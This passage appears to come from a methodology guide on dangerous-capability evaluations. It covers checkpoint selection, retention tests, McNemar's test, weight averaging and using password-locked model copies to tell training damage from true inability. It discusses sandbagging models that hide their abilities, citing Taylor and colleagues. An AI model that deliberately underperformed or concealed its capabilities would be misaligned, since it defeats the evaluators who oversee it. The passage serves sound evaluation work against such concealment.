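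Some published protocols use separate sets of questions for choosing a checkpoint and for the final tests. *PragReST* (2026) describes saving a checkpoint after every update and choosing among them on a fixed set that shares no items with the final tests. Wallace and colleagues used one collection of security challenges for early stopping and another for the final results. When questions are scarce, the evaluator can split one set in half many times and average the results, as in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the difference between the gains on the two halves to measure how much selection inflates the result.

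Statistical corrections are less dependable. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a correction that shrinks the measured gains removed most of the average error, but some results from the smallest sets were still as much as 8.5 points too low or 5.8 points too high. An uncorrected score is especially misleading if the model has also forgotten something, because the inflation can hide the damage.

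### Telling a damaged model from an incapable one

If a model scores 20% on a long programming task after elicitation fine-tuning, it may be unable to do better, or the training may have damaged an ability the task needs. Several checks can help the evaluator tell which, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least effort.

The evaluator scores the starting model and every checkpoint, each with the best known prompt. If the starting model clearly beats a later checkpoint, training has lowered the score. If the score peaks and then falls, the harm probably came after the peak. As explained earlier, a rising score doesn't rule out damage. A score that stays low is the hardest to interpret, since an incapable model and a failed elicitation would both produce it. With the starting model, 10 checkpoints, five prompts and 100 questions, this check takes 5,500 answers. For long tasks,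 the evaluator could try all the prompts on the starting model and the last checkpoint, and only the best two on the others.

**Retention tests should cover the skills the task needs.** For a programming task, they might ask the model to write valid requests to software tools, follow a list of instructions, recall common library functions and fix a small bug after reading an error message. Every model should be tested with the same settings. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for the starting model and all the fine-tuned checkpoints on five general tests, but four of the five are multiple-choice tests scored from probabilities. Lin and colleagues found that higher learning rates did less damage on such tests than on mathematics and programming, so evaluating a programming agent calls for tests that require the model to write its answers.

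These tests take little compute but need a fair number of questions. If 10% of answers go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the evaluator needs about 470 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point drop. A drop shows that the model lost a skill, but not how much this affected the target score. If the skills are independent, dividing the target score by the fraction of each skill that the model retained gives a rough estimate of the score without the loss. In the three-factor example, 49.4% divided by (0.65/0.80) × (0.80/0.95) is 72.2%, the correct value. Real skills overlap, so the estimate can justify further investigation but is too unreliable to report as a score. Even without a drop, the model may have lost something that the tests didn't cover.

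The evaluator compares the starting model's answers with the trained model's and reads the ones that went from right to wrong. Unfinished responses, unreadable answers and rejected tool requests suggest damage that a different prompt or grader might get around. Confident factual errors suggest that the model has lost knowledge, or at least has more trouble reaching it.

McNemar's test helps separate such changes from luck. If b answers got worse and c got better, the evaluator computes

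(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than about 5% of the time. With 12 answers worse and 3 better, the result is 5.4, which is good evidence of a real decline. With 30 worse and 21 better, the net loss is also 9 answers, but the result is only 1.6.

Even an unchanged model will get some questions right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Running the starting model twice shows how many such changes to expect. Reading 30 long transcripts might take a few hours. The main weakness is that the comparison only works on questions the starting model got right. If it solves only 2 questions out of 100, there is almost nothing to compare, and the evaluator may learn more by comparing an early checkpoint with a later one.

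Evaluators can give the same training to a password-locked copy of the model, using an ability whose true level they know. If the training brings the copy's score without the password close to its original score with the password, inability becomes a likelier explanation for the real model's low score. If the copy's score with the password falls sharply, damage from the training becomes a likelier explanation.

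The evaluator can't lock the target capability itself, because the purpose of the test is to find out whether the model has it. The best substitute is a related ability that the model shows openly, such as solving easier problems of the same kind. The lock also has to make a measurable difference to the model's scores. Taylor and colleagues required their sandbagging models to score at least 10 points higher with the password than without it on at least one test, and required the difference to be significant on McNemar's test at 100 samples.

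This check probably takes the most work, because the evaluator has to build the lock and then repeat the elicitation run. They also need access to the weights or a fine-tuning service. Success on the copy doesn't prove that the same method would work on the real model, because artificial locks may be easier to open.

If the earlier checks point to damage, the evaluator can average the trained weights with the starting weights, or repeat the training with a lower learning rate or with replay, and then test the model again. A higher target score on new questions would show that the earlier result was too low. Averaging is a good first choice because it needs no new training data and so can't teach the model the missing skill. It also requires only a few more rounds of testing, while a new training run takes about as much compute as the first.

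A failed repair is weaker evidence than a successful one, because averaging weights may undo the elicitation along with the damage, and a lower learning rate may again stop short of the target. If several different repairs fail, retention is good and the same method works on a locked copy, the model probably lacks the capability. However, a skill hidden more deeply than the one in the copy could produce the same results.
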